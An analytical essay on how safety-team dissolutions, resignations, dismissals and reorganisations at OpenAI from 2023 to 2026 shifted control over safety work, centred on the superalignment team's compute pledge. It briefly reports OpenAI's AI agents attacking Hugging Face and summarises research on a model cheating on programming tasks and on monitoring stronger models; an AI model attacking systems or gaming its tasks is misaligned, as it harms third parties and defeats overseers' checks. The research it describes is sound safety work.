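# Safety team dissolutions and departures as changes of control inside AI developers

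## Leaders, rules and staff as three levels of control

Companies that develop advanced AI systems employ safety staff to study how those systems could cause harm, test them before release, monitor them in use and report what they find. At OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, safety staff and teams have changed often. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could keep AI systems smarter than humans under control. By May 2024 it had dissolved the team, and both of the team's leaders left that month. By October 2026 the company had its third head of safety systems in under three years and had just dismissed three safety researchers. Sam Altman remained chief executive from May 2024 to October 2026.

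All of those changes could happen without a new chief executive or a new written rule. Control of an organisation can shift through a change in its leaders, its rules or the staff who carry out its decisions. In a company, the rules are its formal governance: the board, the oversight committees, the legal structure and the written policies on who may decide what. A change of leader or board is easy to notice, but a change of staff is harder to interpret because the company's published policies may stay the same.

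### Government, regime and state

The three levels come from comparative politics, which compares countries' political systems. Svend-Erik Skaaning's *Political Regimes and Their Changes* (2006) defines a government as the small group of decision-makers who control and coordinate the execution of political decisions. It defines a regime as the fundamental rules, written and unwritten, that the main political actors accept. These rules determine who holds power, how people get into the main posts, and what limits they face once there. The state is defined as a fairly permanent set of administrative, enforcement and judicial organisations that claims a monopoly on binding decisions in a territory. A government works through the state, mainly through its bureaucracy, but is not part of it.

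Skaaning cites Stephanie Lawson (1993) and Robert Fishman's *Rethinking State and Regime* (1990) on the need to keep these levels apart. Citing Lawson, he argues that anyone who treats the regime as simply the group in power will see too little change in politics, since a rival group can take office under the same rules and want quite different things. The levels also differ in how long they last. Governments succeed each other under one regime, and a state can outlive several regimes.

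Fishman used the distinction to trace how Spain, Portugal and Greece took different routes to democracy in the mid-1970s. His footnote on Iran bears more directly on staff. In the last days or months of the Shah's rule, he writes, first the government bureaucrats and ultimately the army seem to have refused to carry out state functions. The Shah still held office, but his staff no longer carried out his orders.

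### Where a company differs from a state

Executives hire and fire a company's staff, so staff are often the least durable part of a company, unlike the apparatus of a state, which is its most durable part. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, put all of the company's safety teams under a new boss with a memo. If employees stopped work as the Shah's bureaucrats did, the company might replace them within weeks. A change among safety staff may therefore only reflect an executive's decision, and the analogy with states doesn't justify assuming that staff have power of their own.

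Staff may still have some leverage. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin argues that AI companies are afraid of their staff deciding that they work for "the bad guys", because the companies would then struggle to keep and hire the talent they need. Wiblin is urging employees to object and, if necessary, quit, so he has a reason to rate their leverage high. The same piece recounts OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which that fear evidently did not prevent.

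A company's rules are also less independent of its leaders than those of a constitutional state. Executives usually play a large part in writing company policies, and only the board has formal authority over the chief executive. With those reservations, the three levels apply to OpenAI as follows.

| Level | In a country | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Government | The chief executive, Sam Altman, and the executives under him |
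| Rules | Regime | The board; its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety decisions; the Preparedness Framework, a written policy on dangerous capabilities |
| Staff | State apparatus | The safety teams, among them Safety Systems and, until 2024, superalignment |

Some bodies belong to more than one level. The Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises OpenAI's leadership, gets its mandate from the rules, but its value depends on its members. Unwritten rules are also hard to place. Skaaning counts an unwritten rule as part of a regime if breaking it brings some sanction from others, and a company can have such rules, for example that nobody announces a launch date before the testers have reported. Formal governance covers only written rules. Because unwritten rules depend on the habits of the staff, they can disappear when someone leaves.

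### Five kinds of staff-level event

Dissolution ends a team as a unit with its own head and budget, so the work immediately loses the person whose job was to ask for resources for it. The employees and written policies may all stay. When OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team, it said that its research teams would absorb the work, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). It can be hard to tell whether a team has been dissolved. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had ended its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this, but according to Constantin's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), nobody disputed that separate senior staff were now in charge of biological and cyber risk.

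An employee who resigns chooses when to leave. The company loses that person's knowledge and standing, but the post, the team and its budget remain for a successor. Some people who resign also make their reasons public. Jan Leike, one of the two superalignment leaders, criticised OpenAI in a thread on X as he left. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported public resignations by safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026.

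A dismissal removes the same things, but the employer chooses when, and there is usually no handover. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, wrote that a guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. By his own account in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had just investigated an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His dismissal therefore abruptly ended a working contact with an outside investigator. It did not change OpenAI's stated commitments, and the company said it was still finalising contracts with third-party safety assessors, in the statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*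 prints in full. Dismissals may also teach the remaining staff what is safe to say, though the two sides dispute the lesson here. OpenAI says the three broke its policies on sensitive information, while the researchers, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), fear that the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Reassignment moves a person to other work inside the company. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that Aleksander Madry led the Preparedness team from 2023 until mid-2024, when OpenAI gave him a role focused on AI reasoning. The team lost its leader but kept its responsibilities, and former colleagues could still consult him. Of the five events, this is probably the easiest to reverse and the hardest to see from outside.

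A reporting line is the chain of managers to whom a team answers. Chen's memo of July 2026 changed it for the safety teams by placing them under Mia Glaese, in a new post as vice president of research and safety. Such a change immediately affects who settles disagreements between a researcher who wants to launch and a tester who wants another week, and presumably who divides money and chips between them. The teams, their members and the written policies stay the same. Chen said he wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions, according to Wired, as cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).

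These events usually happen together. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left as part of that same reorganisation, so nobody can cleanly attribute what followed to his exit or to the new reporting line. A fair test has to count both gains and losses, because each kind of event has an opposite. OpenAI hired a new Head of Preparedness in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, and in October Madry, who had left in May, announced that he was coming back to work on safety.

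### A question that evidence could settle

Do staff-level events alter a developer's safety conduct, meaning what it observably does about safety, more than changes in formal governance do? One test is whether safety conduct changes in the months after safety staff change while the chief executive and the written rules stay the same, and whether it changes more than when the rules change and the staff stay.

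Safety conduct includes how many people a developer assigns to safety work and how much compute they get. Compute is the computing power, chiefly specialised chips, on which all AI research runs. Leike complained about compute in 2024, though developers rarely publish the figures. Conduct also includes which dangers a developer tests for, how long the tests last and whether they finish before launch. A developer may also delay or restrict a release, publish findings, above all in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), or let outsiders examine its models or records, as OpenAI did with METR. An actual delay counts as conduct, unlike a promise such as the May 2024 statement by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company was willing to delay releases for safety. In 2026 OpenAI said that it had delayed parts of the development and launch of a model called Astra while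 it strengthened safeguards, although outsiders have to take the company's word for the reason.

The staff hypothesis, one of three rival answers, holds that a developer's staff affect its conduct more than its written rules do. If so, conduct should change when staff leave, even if the rules stay the same, and it should change in the area where those people worked. For example, Korbak's departure should harm outside investigators' access sooner than it harms testing for biological risks. A new policy carried out by the same staff should make little difference.

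The rules hypothesis predicts that a developer's conduct will stay the same when staff leave. If a policy requires a certain test before launch, whoever now holds the job will run it. Conduct should change when the board, a committee or a policy changes, even if the same people keep doing the work.

Under the executive hypothesis, staff and rules only follow what the leaders want. The order of events is the most important evidence for or against it. If it is right, resources or testing should shift before staff leave or at the same time, and changes in staff and rules should come in clusters and in the same direction. Leike's exit partly fits this pattern. If he was right about compute, the shortage came first and his resignation resulted from it. Madry's return also fits, since Infobae reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked him to come back and that Altman was grateful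 he had agreed.

A single episode rarely shows whether leaders, rules or staff determined a developer's decision. In September 2026, about two months after the July reorganisation, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first model to receive that rating under the Preparedness Framework. The written threshold may have worked regardless of who was in charge of safety. Alternatively, executives could have ordered the delays on their own judgement, or the remaining safety staff could have persuaded them to do so. Astra was also more dangerous than its predecessors, and greater danger can make a company more careful even if its leaders, rules and staff stay the same. Separating these explanations requires comparing several events across several developers.

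Ordinary turnover also makes safety departures harder to interpret. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va* (2026) reports that two senior commercial executives, Brad Lightcap and Denise Dresser, announced their departures from OpenAI in the same weeks of August 2026 that its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* acknowledges that people leave companies for many reasons. A run of safety departures is weak evidence about safety unless safety staff were leaving at a higher rate than the rest of the company at the time.

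### Main staff-level events, 2023 to 2026

*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) also helps date the succession of heads of safety systems, and *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) helps date the dismissals. Unannounced departures are missing, so the lack of a line for 2025 does not show that little happened that year.

| Date | Event | Kind | Source |
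|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI forms the superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Formation | Axios |
| October 2023 | OpenAI announces the Preparedness team, which Madry goes on to lead | Formation | Infobae |
| May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike leave; OpenAI confirms the end of the superalignment team | Resignation, dissolution | Axios |
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI moves Madry from Preparedness to work on AI reasoning | Reassignment | Infobae |
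| 2024 | Heidecke succeeds Lilian Weng as head of safety systems | Succession | Stan |
| February 2026 | Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resign publicly | Resignation | Barrett |
| 2026, before July | OpenAI hires a Head of Preparedness | Hiring | Engadget |
| 2026, before August | OpenAI disbands its Mission Alignment team | Dissolution | Tom's Guide |
| May 2026 | Madry leaves OpenAI | Resignation | Infobae |
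| July 2026 | Heidecke leaves; the safety teams move under Glaese; Saachi Jain becomes interim head of safety systems | Departure, changed reporting line | Stan |
| July 2026 | Joshua Achiam, former head of Mission Alignment, announces his departure | Resignation | Expansión |
| End of July 2026 | OpenAI ends the Preparedness team, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies it | Disputed dissolution | Constantin |
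| August 2026 | Bakalar, head of ethics, leaves OpenAI | Departure | Expansión |
| 1 October 2026 (first report) | OpenAI dismisses Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni | Dismissal | Bot Mutiny |
| Early October 2026 | David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigns | Resignation | Infobae |
| October 2026 | Madry announces his return to OpenAI | Return | Infobae |

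## Computing power and the end of OpenAI's superalignment team

A safety team can lose control of its work if other people decide how much compute it gets, even if it keeps its name, staff and task. This seems to have happened to OpenAI's superalignment team before the company dissolved it in May 2024, though most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources.

### A research plan that depended on compute

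OpenAI announced the team in *Introducing Superalignment* on 5 July 2023. In the announcement, Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, asked how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. They thought such systems could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. They aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, and specified in a footnote that a solution had to include evidence that would convince other machine learning and safety researchers.

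Sutskever and Leike expected reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers used to train AI systems' behaviour, to fail with systems much smarter than the people judging them. In this method, people judge a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one.

The superalignment team proposed to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as able as a human researcher, and have it work on aligning its successors, using "vast amounts of compute". The team would first need a training method in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. It would then check the resulting model with automated searches for bad behaviour and for warning signs in the model's internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its checks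 caught them. This work requires training and running models, many of them presumably large, so a shortage of chips would hinder this team more than one that mainly wrote policy.

The pledge of compute was therefore central to the plan. OpenAI said that over four years it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured to date. Leike wrote on Twitter that this was "not a small amount" and that most of his earlier alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

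### Who decided what the team received

For the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work. They said the team never received the pledged compute and instead got far less than 20% of the company's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

A research team that needed more chips between budgets could request "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects. According to the same sources, OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the superalignment team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and others took part in the decisions. BTW Media also reported that the company often refused requests for even part of the promised compute, though the two reports may share some sources.

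So the company's public promise gave the team no computing power it could use without asking. Each quarter, and again for each new project, the team had to request it from executives who also had to find chips for everything else OpenAI was doing. In practice, this gave those executives a large say in which experiments the team could run, and they could stop a line of research without forbidding it. In December 2023 the team published a paper on experiments in which a less powerful model supervised a more powerful one, but one of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

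Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their vested shares or both, and they may also have had grievances. Research teams nearly always want more chips than they get, and Kahn doesn't report how often OpenAI refused requests from other teams, so the refusals alone don't show that it singled out the superalignment team. The claim that the team never came near 20% is better supported, because all of his sources agreed on it and OpenAI could have rebutted it by releasing the actual figure. The company, McGrew and Murati did not respond to his requests for comment.

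### Twenty per cent a year, or five

The team could not have determined whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, even with full access to the company's accounts. One source told Kahn that there was never a clear measure of how to calculate the 20%. The team didn't know whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The source gave the last schedule as a hypothetical, not as an estimate of what the team got.

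Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023, and call one chip's work for one year a chip-year. On the first reading, the team gets 2,000 chips for all four years, or 8,000 chip-years. On the second, it gets 20% of one year's work by all 10,000 chips, or 2,000 chip-years, spread over four years at 500 a year. The back-loaded schedule reaches the same total as the second reading but leaves most of it until the end.

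| Schedule | Chips in each of years 1 to 3 | Chips in year 4 | Four-year total (chip-years) | Due after ten months (chip-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | about 1,670 |
| 5% each year | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | about 420 |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 100 | 1,700 | 2,000 | about 80 |

The team lasted about ten months. By then, the first schedule would have given it twenty times as much computing power as the third, and OpenAI could have said that either one kept its promise. On the second schedule, the team could have received exactly what the company promised and still truthfully complained that it never came close to 20%. The treatment Kahn's sources describe clearly broke the promise only if the promise meant the first schedule.

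The phrase "secured to date" also ties the pledge to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's stock of chips doubled every year, the company would have 80,000 in the fourth year. The 2,000 chips of the most generous schedule would then be 2.5% of its compute, and the 500 chips of the second schedule about 0.6%. Anyone who took the pledge to mean a fifth of whatever OpenAI owned would have expected far more than it offered on any reading.

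The plan offers some support for a back-loaded schedule, because it called for the most compute at the end, once the automated researcher existed. But the team needed experiments in the early years to build that researcher, and OpenAI reportedly refused its requests in the first year. If OpenAI had such a schedule in mind, it would probably also have told the team. The four years run until July 2027, so on this reading OpenAI could still claim in October 2026, more than two years after dissolving the team, that the deadline had not passed.

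### A promise to the team or to the whole company

On 22 July 2024, five members of the US Senate (2024) wrote to Sam Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking. They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would keep its promise, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024). The next day Altman posted that, "as we said last july", OpenAI would allocate at least 20% of its computing power to "safety efforts across the entire company". OpenAI had answered yes but avoided the question about the percentage, and Altman did not say in his post how much computing power it had used.

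OpenAI's July 2023 announcement only partly supports the claim that the company promised the 20% of compute to the superalignment team. In the main text, OpenAI dedicates the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". In the next sentence, it calls the new team its chief basic research bet and says it expects many teams to contribute. On this wording, other teams could use some of the 20%. At least one newspaper read it that way at the time: the South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating the compute to the problem and also forming a new team.

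In the introduction to the same announcement, however, OpenAI says it is starting a new team and dedicating 20% of its secured compute "to this effort". Most readers would probably take "this effort" to mean the team's work, as Kahn's sources did.

Altman's version is wrong on a different point, which kind of work the pledge covered. In the announcement, OpenAI pledged the compute only for superintelligence alignment. It treated that work as separate from, and additional to, its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse, bias and disinformation. "Safety efforts across the entire company" would include all of this work. So OpenAI can fairly say that it never reserved the 20% for one team, but not that it had promised the compute to safety work in general. The senators had made Altman's broader description easier to give by calling the pledge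 one for "research on AI safety". They and Altman also left out the words "secured to date". Taken literally, their wording makes the promise larger.

*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports a figure OpenAI gave in August 2026 for its new monitoring, whereas the 2023 pledge was 20% of a fixed stock of compute for research on a future problem. Under Altman's wording, however, compute used for monitoring could count towards the pledged 20%. A company could then meet the target without any experiments on how to control a system smarter than its supervisors. The superalignment team no longer had a head who could object when Altman offered that wording.

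### May 2024

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. Leike explained his reasons on X on 17 May. OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company, according to Kahn. John Schulman, another cofounder, was to lead research on the risks of more powerful models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team* (2024), which cites Wired.

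Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time and had reached a breaking point. He wanted more attention to security, safety and alignment, and accused the company of letting safety culture and processes take "a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the previous few months and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

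Leike's "sometimes" suggests a milder problem than the routine refusals Kahn's sources describe. He may have judged the problem less severe. He was also writing under his own name, at a time when OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the vested shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said that the company had never used that clause and that he had not known about it, but people leaving OpenAI still had a financial reason to choose their words carefully.

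In reply, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They called for rigorous testing, "a very tight feedback loop" and world-class security. In the passages Kahn quotes, they neither deny refusing the team compute nor mention the 20%.

Kahn reads their reply as a shift from theoretical work on future models to testing those under development. That contrast doesn't quite fit the superalignment team, whose plan consisted largely of experiments. Sutskever and Leike had written in 2023 that researchers could study many of these problems empirically on existing models. The two sides differed more over which systems to prepare for. Testing the next model can show whether it is dangerous now, but doesn't by itself show how to supervise a model whose work people can no longer judge,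 which was the team's purpose.

The dissolution does not by itself show that OpenAI's leaders had stopped caring about safety. They may have thought testing was a better use of scarce chips than a speculative four-year programme. They also had an ordinary managerial reason to move the team's members elsewhere, since both of its heads had left within a week. But the leaders renewed the pledge in broader terms that summer. If they had changed their minds about the programme, they could have said so and withdrawn the pledge instead.

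Altman gave a blunter explanation two years later. He told the New Yorker that so many safety researchers had left because his "vibes" didn't fit much of traditional AI safety work, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. This favours the executive hypothesis, on which staff and rules follow what the leaders want. But he was explaining the departures in retrospect, and his remark doesn't show how anyone at OpenAI decided on a request for chips in early 2024.

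If the team had been short of compute for months, comparing OpenAI's conduct just before and just after May 2024 will understate how much this research lost. The dissolution took away the team's head and budget, but the budget was already small by then.

### What the board crisis did to the team's compute

In November 2023 OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, voted to fire Altman. The company rehired him after its staff revolted. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute got worse afterward. Another disagreed, saying the team had faced the same problems from the start.

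Sutskever's absence is a plausible mechanism for what the five describe. He left the board, never returned to work at OpenAI and, according to people familiar with the team, played no further part in directing it, despite reports that he was still leading it remotely. Kahn's sources said that he had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. If so, the team had no effective advocate when each new budget was set after November. Leike's complaint in May about "the past few months" also fits this timing.

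But five people who worked around the same team may not be independent witnesses, and people easily date a slow decline from the most dramatic event they remember. Kahn reports no quarterly figures, and demand for chips elsewhere in the company may also have grown that winter. Sutskever's testimony gives the dissenting source some support. He told a court in May 2026 that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Business Standard's *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*. His distrust of Altman was therefore older than the superalignment team, which makes November 2023 a less obvious starting point for the team's difficulties, though it doesn't show that Altman knew of the distrust or that it affected any budget.

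The same testimony counts against the idea that the refusals were simply revenge. Sutskever said that he and Murati had talked about Altman's behaviour for a long time before they discussed removing him. Yet Murati was among the executives who refused the team's requests. Her part is easier to explain by the team's loss of an advocate than by a wish to punish Altman's opponents.

OpenAI's records could probably settle the matter if they show the team's budget for each quarter from July 2023 and the proportion of its flex requests that succeeded, along with the same figures for other research teams. The five sources are right if the team's success rate fell after November while other teams' rates held steady, and the dissenter is right if it was low from the beginning. Without those records, the five sources' account seems somewhat more likely, mainly because Sutskever's absence would be a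 clear cause of the drop.

If this account is right, formal governance and safety staff were not independent causes here. The board used its formal power over the chief executive in November 2023 and failed. As a result, the superalignment team lost its advocate. The team then got less compute, and Leike gave the shortage as one of his reasons for leaving in May 2024. These events form a single chain, so they are not separate evidence about boards and about staff.

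Whether the episode supports the staff hypothesis also depends on when Sutskever's departure is dated. According to the five sources, he stopped working with the team in November 2023, and the resources for his area shrank afterwards, as the staff hypothesis predicts. Going by his formal exit in May 2024, the compute shortage would seem to have come first, which suggests that executives had already made their choice and the staff merely reacted to it.

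## What happens to people, knowledge and projects when a safety team ends

OpenAI reassigned the superalignment team's remaining members in May 2024, so at first it lost little of the team's knowledge beyond what Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike took with them. Any larger loss came later, as more researchers left and managers decided which of the team's projects to continue.

### Who left in 2024

The usual figure for the departures comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that about 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work. By late August 2024 only about 16 were left, which makes about 14 departures, or 47%. Kokotajlo didn't think they had coordinated, and described "people sort of individually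 giving up".

| Person | Left OpenAI | Went on to |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | Found the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress |
| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | Found his own AI company |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Anthropic |
| Collin Burns | By August 2024 | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | August 2024 | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati |
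| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | Independent policy research |
| Lilian Weng | November 2024 | Thinking Machines Lab |

Goldman also names Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov, and mentions William Saunders as a former colleague of Kokotajlo's. Salib notes in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024) that Cullen O'Keefe had left the governance team by May. With the first five people in the table, that makes 13 names, close to the 14 departures Kokotajlo's numbers imply. Some of the 13 may not belong to his 30, but the number of departures looks about right.

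The base of 30 is harder to check. Kokotajlo decided who counted as working on AGI safety, and he had left four months before he gave the figure, so he must have learned of most later exits from friends or public posts. If 40 people had done such work, the same 14 departures would be 35%. The superalignment team alone had about 27 members, including its two heads, so his 30 was probably mostly that team and a few people near it. OpenAI defended its safety record in a statement to Goldman but gave no number of its own.

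The estimate also came to cover more people as others repeated it. In October, Meyer (2024) wrote in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had gone. Kokotajlo had not counted the many people who worked on the safety of current products. In the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the court heard that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field (2026). That 200 and Kokotajlo's 16 cover different groups, so the difference between them is not evidence of a recovery.

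OpenAI's workforce grew from about 770 in November 2023 to about 1,700 in October 2024. A company hiring at that rate could have replaced 14 researchers, unless its leaders had other priorities or suitable people no longer wanted to join. Kokotajlo's figures don't show whether OpenAI replaced them.

### Who inherited the work

Schulman took over alignment research as its scientific lead, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*. He left about three months later. By 2026 OpenAI again had an alignment team, which Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, listed at the trial among the company's safety groups. He said it helps train models in ways that "align with human values". That is much broader than supervising systems smarter than people, though a short description in court is limited evidence of the team's actual work.

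A second OpenAI team, AGI Readiness, ended that October. It had advised the company's executives and board on whether OpenAI and the world could handle increasingly capable AI. Its head, Miles Brundage, announced the end of the team along with his own departure.

In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage says he wanted to publish on more subjects than OpenAI's review process made practical. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write the company's publication rules, but the limits had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased, and to have readers see him that way, since people rightly question policy ideas from a company with money at stake. Finally, he felt he had already told the executives and the board much of what he had to say.

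Meyer suggests another reason. OpenAI had hired several senior policy people over the years, and Brundage's job had narrowed as they arrived. The company had just put his economics group under its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, which Meyer thinks may have finally led him to leave. Meyer is guessing from the order of events, and Brundage doesn't say this himself. If the guess is right, AGI Readiness, like the superalignment team, lost part of its work before it formally ended.

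The economists therefore had a clear new boss. Some other projects went to Joshua Achiam, who was building a team called Mission Alignment, and OpenAI spread the remaining staff among teams that Brundage didn't name. Neither Brundage nor Meyer names anyone who took over advising the board on readiness.

No one seems to have clearly taken over the team's work on concentration of power, either. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified in 2026 that the team worried about a few companies controlling too much of the world's AI capability (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's lawyers called her to help their side, but her account fits what she wrote to colleagues when she left OpenAI in late 2024, which was that she could not see a place for herself to continue this kind of policy research inside the company.

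Mission Alignment lasted less than a year and a half. Altman announced it on 25 September 2024, and in early 2026 OpenAI disbanded it and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team had explained the company's mission to staff and the public, and was supposed to help keep internal operations consistent with that mission, according to Data Phoenix. Achiam became "chief futurist", a job studying how the world will change, and announced his own departure in July 2026. A communications department can explain the mission, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have publicly given anyone else the job of telling executives when they are departing from it. It is unclear how much of that job the seven-person team ever did.

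Any of Brundage's projects still running in early 2026 would thus have changed hands twice in about 16 months, the second time without a publicly named recipient. They may have continued, but an outsider would no longer know whom to ask about them, and a new employee might not either.

Some of Brundage's earlier work lasted much better. His teams had started OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its faults, and had driven its first several system cards. The company went on publishing system cards after he left, and David Robinson led the writing of its safety reports until he resigned in October 2026. People outside the company expect a system card when a model comes out, so somebody has to write it, but they don't notice if the board gets one fewer memo on readiness. The rules hypothesis therefore does fairly well for work that has become routine, which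 continued after the people who started it left, while open-ended work depended much more on particular people.

### What survived of the superalignment programme

Kokotajlo, who had no reason to flatter OpenAI, told Goldman that some former superalignment staff had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. His account suggests that the company did not throw the research away, contrary to what critics of the dissolution sometimes imply. Published research supports him, although its dates need some care.

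In June 2024, weeks after the team ended, OpenAI published a method for breaking GPT-4's internal activity into millions of features, some of which people could interpret. Sutskever, Leike and Wu were co-authors. That month OpenAI also published experiments with a model trained to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Both projects belonged to the superalignment plan, but most of the work on them must have been done before the team ended, so their publication doesn't show which work OpenAI chose to continue.

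Research from 2025 is a better test of what carried over from the superalignment team. In March, Bowen Baker, Leo Gao and other OpenAI researchers showed that a weaker model could catch a stronger one cheating on programming tasks by reading the stronger model's written reasoning. This is close to the team's idea of using AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems. In November, Gao and colleagues published work on small models with most of their internal connections removed so that researchers could trace how they compute an answer. Baker and Gao had both worked on the superalignment team's best-known paper, published in December 2023, so some people and skills clearly carried over.

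OpenAI researchers also did work related to the plan's tests on deliberately misaligned models. In June 2025 they trained models to give wrong answers in a narrow field, found that the models also misbehaved in unrelated fields, and identified an internal feature that helped explain why. They wanted to understand how misalignment spreads, not to test a complete set of checks, so I would count this as a partial continuation only by a loose standard.

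Of the team's lines of research, the one in the December 2023 paper most clearly moved to another developer. The team had used a weaker model in place of human supervisors and tested whether a stronger model would copy the weaker one's mistakes or draw on its own existing knowledge. At least five of the paper's 12 authors left in 2024, including Burns, its lead author. When Leike joined Anthropic that May, he said his new team would work on the same problem, as well as on supervising AI beyond human ability and automating alignment research. In June 2025 he and Burns co-authored a paper on a method for drawing out a model's knowledge without human-labelled answers.

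OpenAI seems to have stopped running the programme as a single undertaking with its own heads and deadline. Separate projects can each succeed without anyone being responsible for whether they add up to a solution that would convince other researchers. Wired reported that the teams responsible for alignment were in the middle of a messy reorganisation in the summer of 2026 (cited in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026), so work that continued in 2025 may since have stopped.

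Papers are an imperfect measure of how much research a company does. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on AGI risk, which would make OpenAI's published work understate its actual research. Papers also don't show how many people or chips a project had. It would be too strong to say the work was lost, but nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI did more or less of it after the team ended.

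### If the most worried people leave

A safety group can return to its earlier size after departures and still reach different decisions. Suppose 30 researchers are about to test a new model. Ten think there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, ten say 10% and ten say 2%, so the median is 10%. Then 14 leave: nine of the most worried, four from the middle and one of the least worried. The median among the 16 who stay is 2%. If the company hires 14 people with much the same mix of views as those 16, it has 30 researchers again, but the median is still 2%.

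Now a test gives a result that is five times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. By Bayes' rule, the odds of danger rise fivefold. Someone who started at 10% should now say about 36%, and someone who started at 2% should say about 9%. If the company delays a launch whenever the median estimate is above 25%, the original group delays and the new group launches, even though everyone read the test correctly and changed their minds only in response to it.

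The effect depends on who is hired. If the 14 recruits had been split almost evenly among the three views, the median would have returned to 10%. The effect also matters less when the evidence is strong. After a result 100 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, even the person who started at 2% should estimate about a 67% chance of danger. This may be why OpenAI could still rate Astra "Critical" in 2026 after so many departures. A selection effect would show up first in ambiguous cases, which outsiders rarely hear about.

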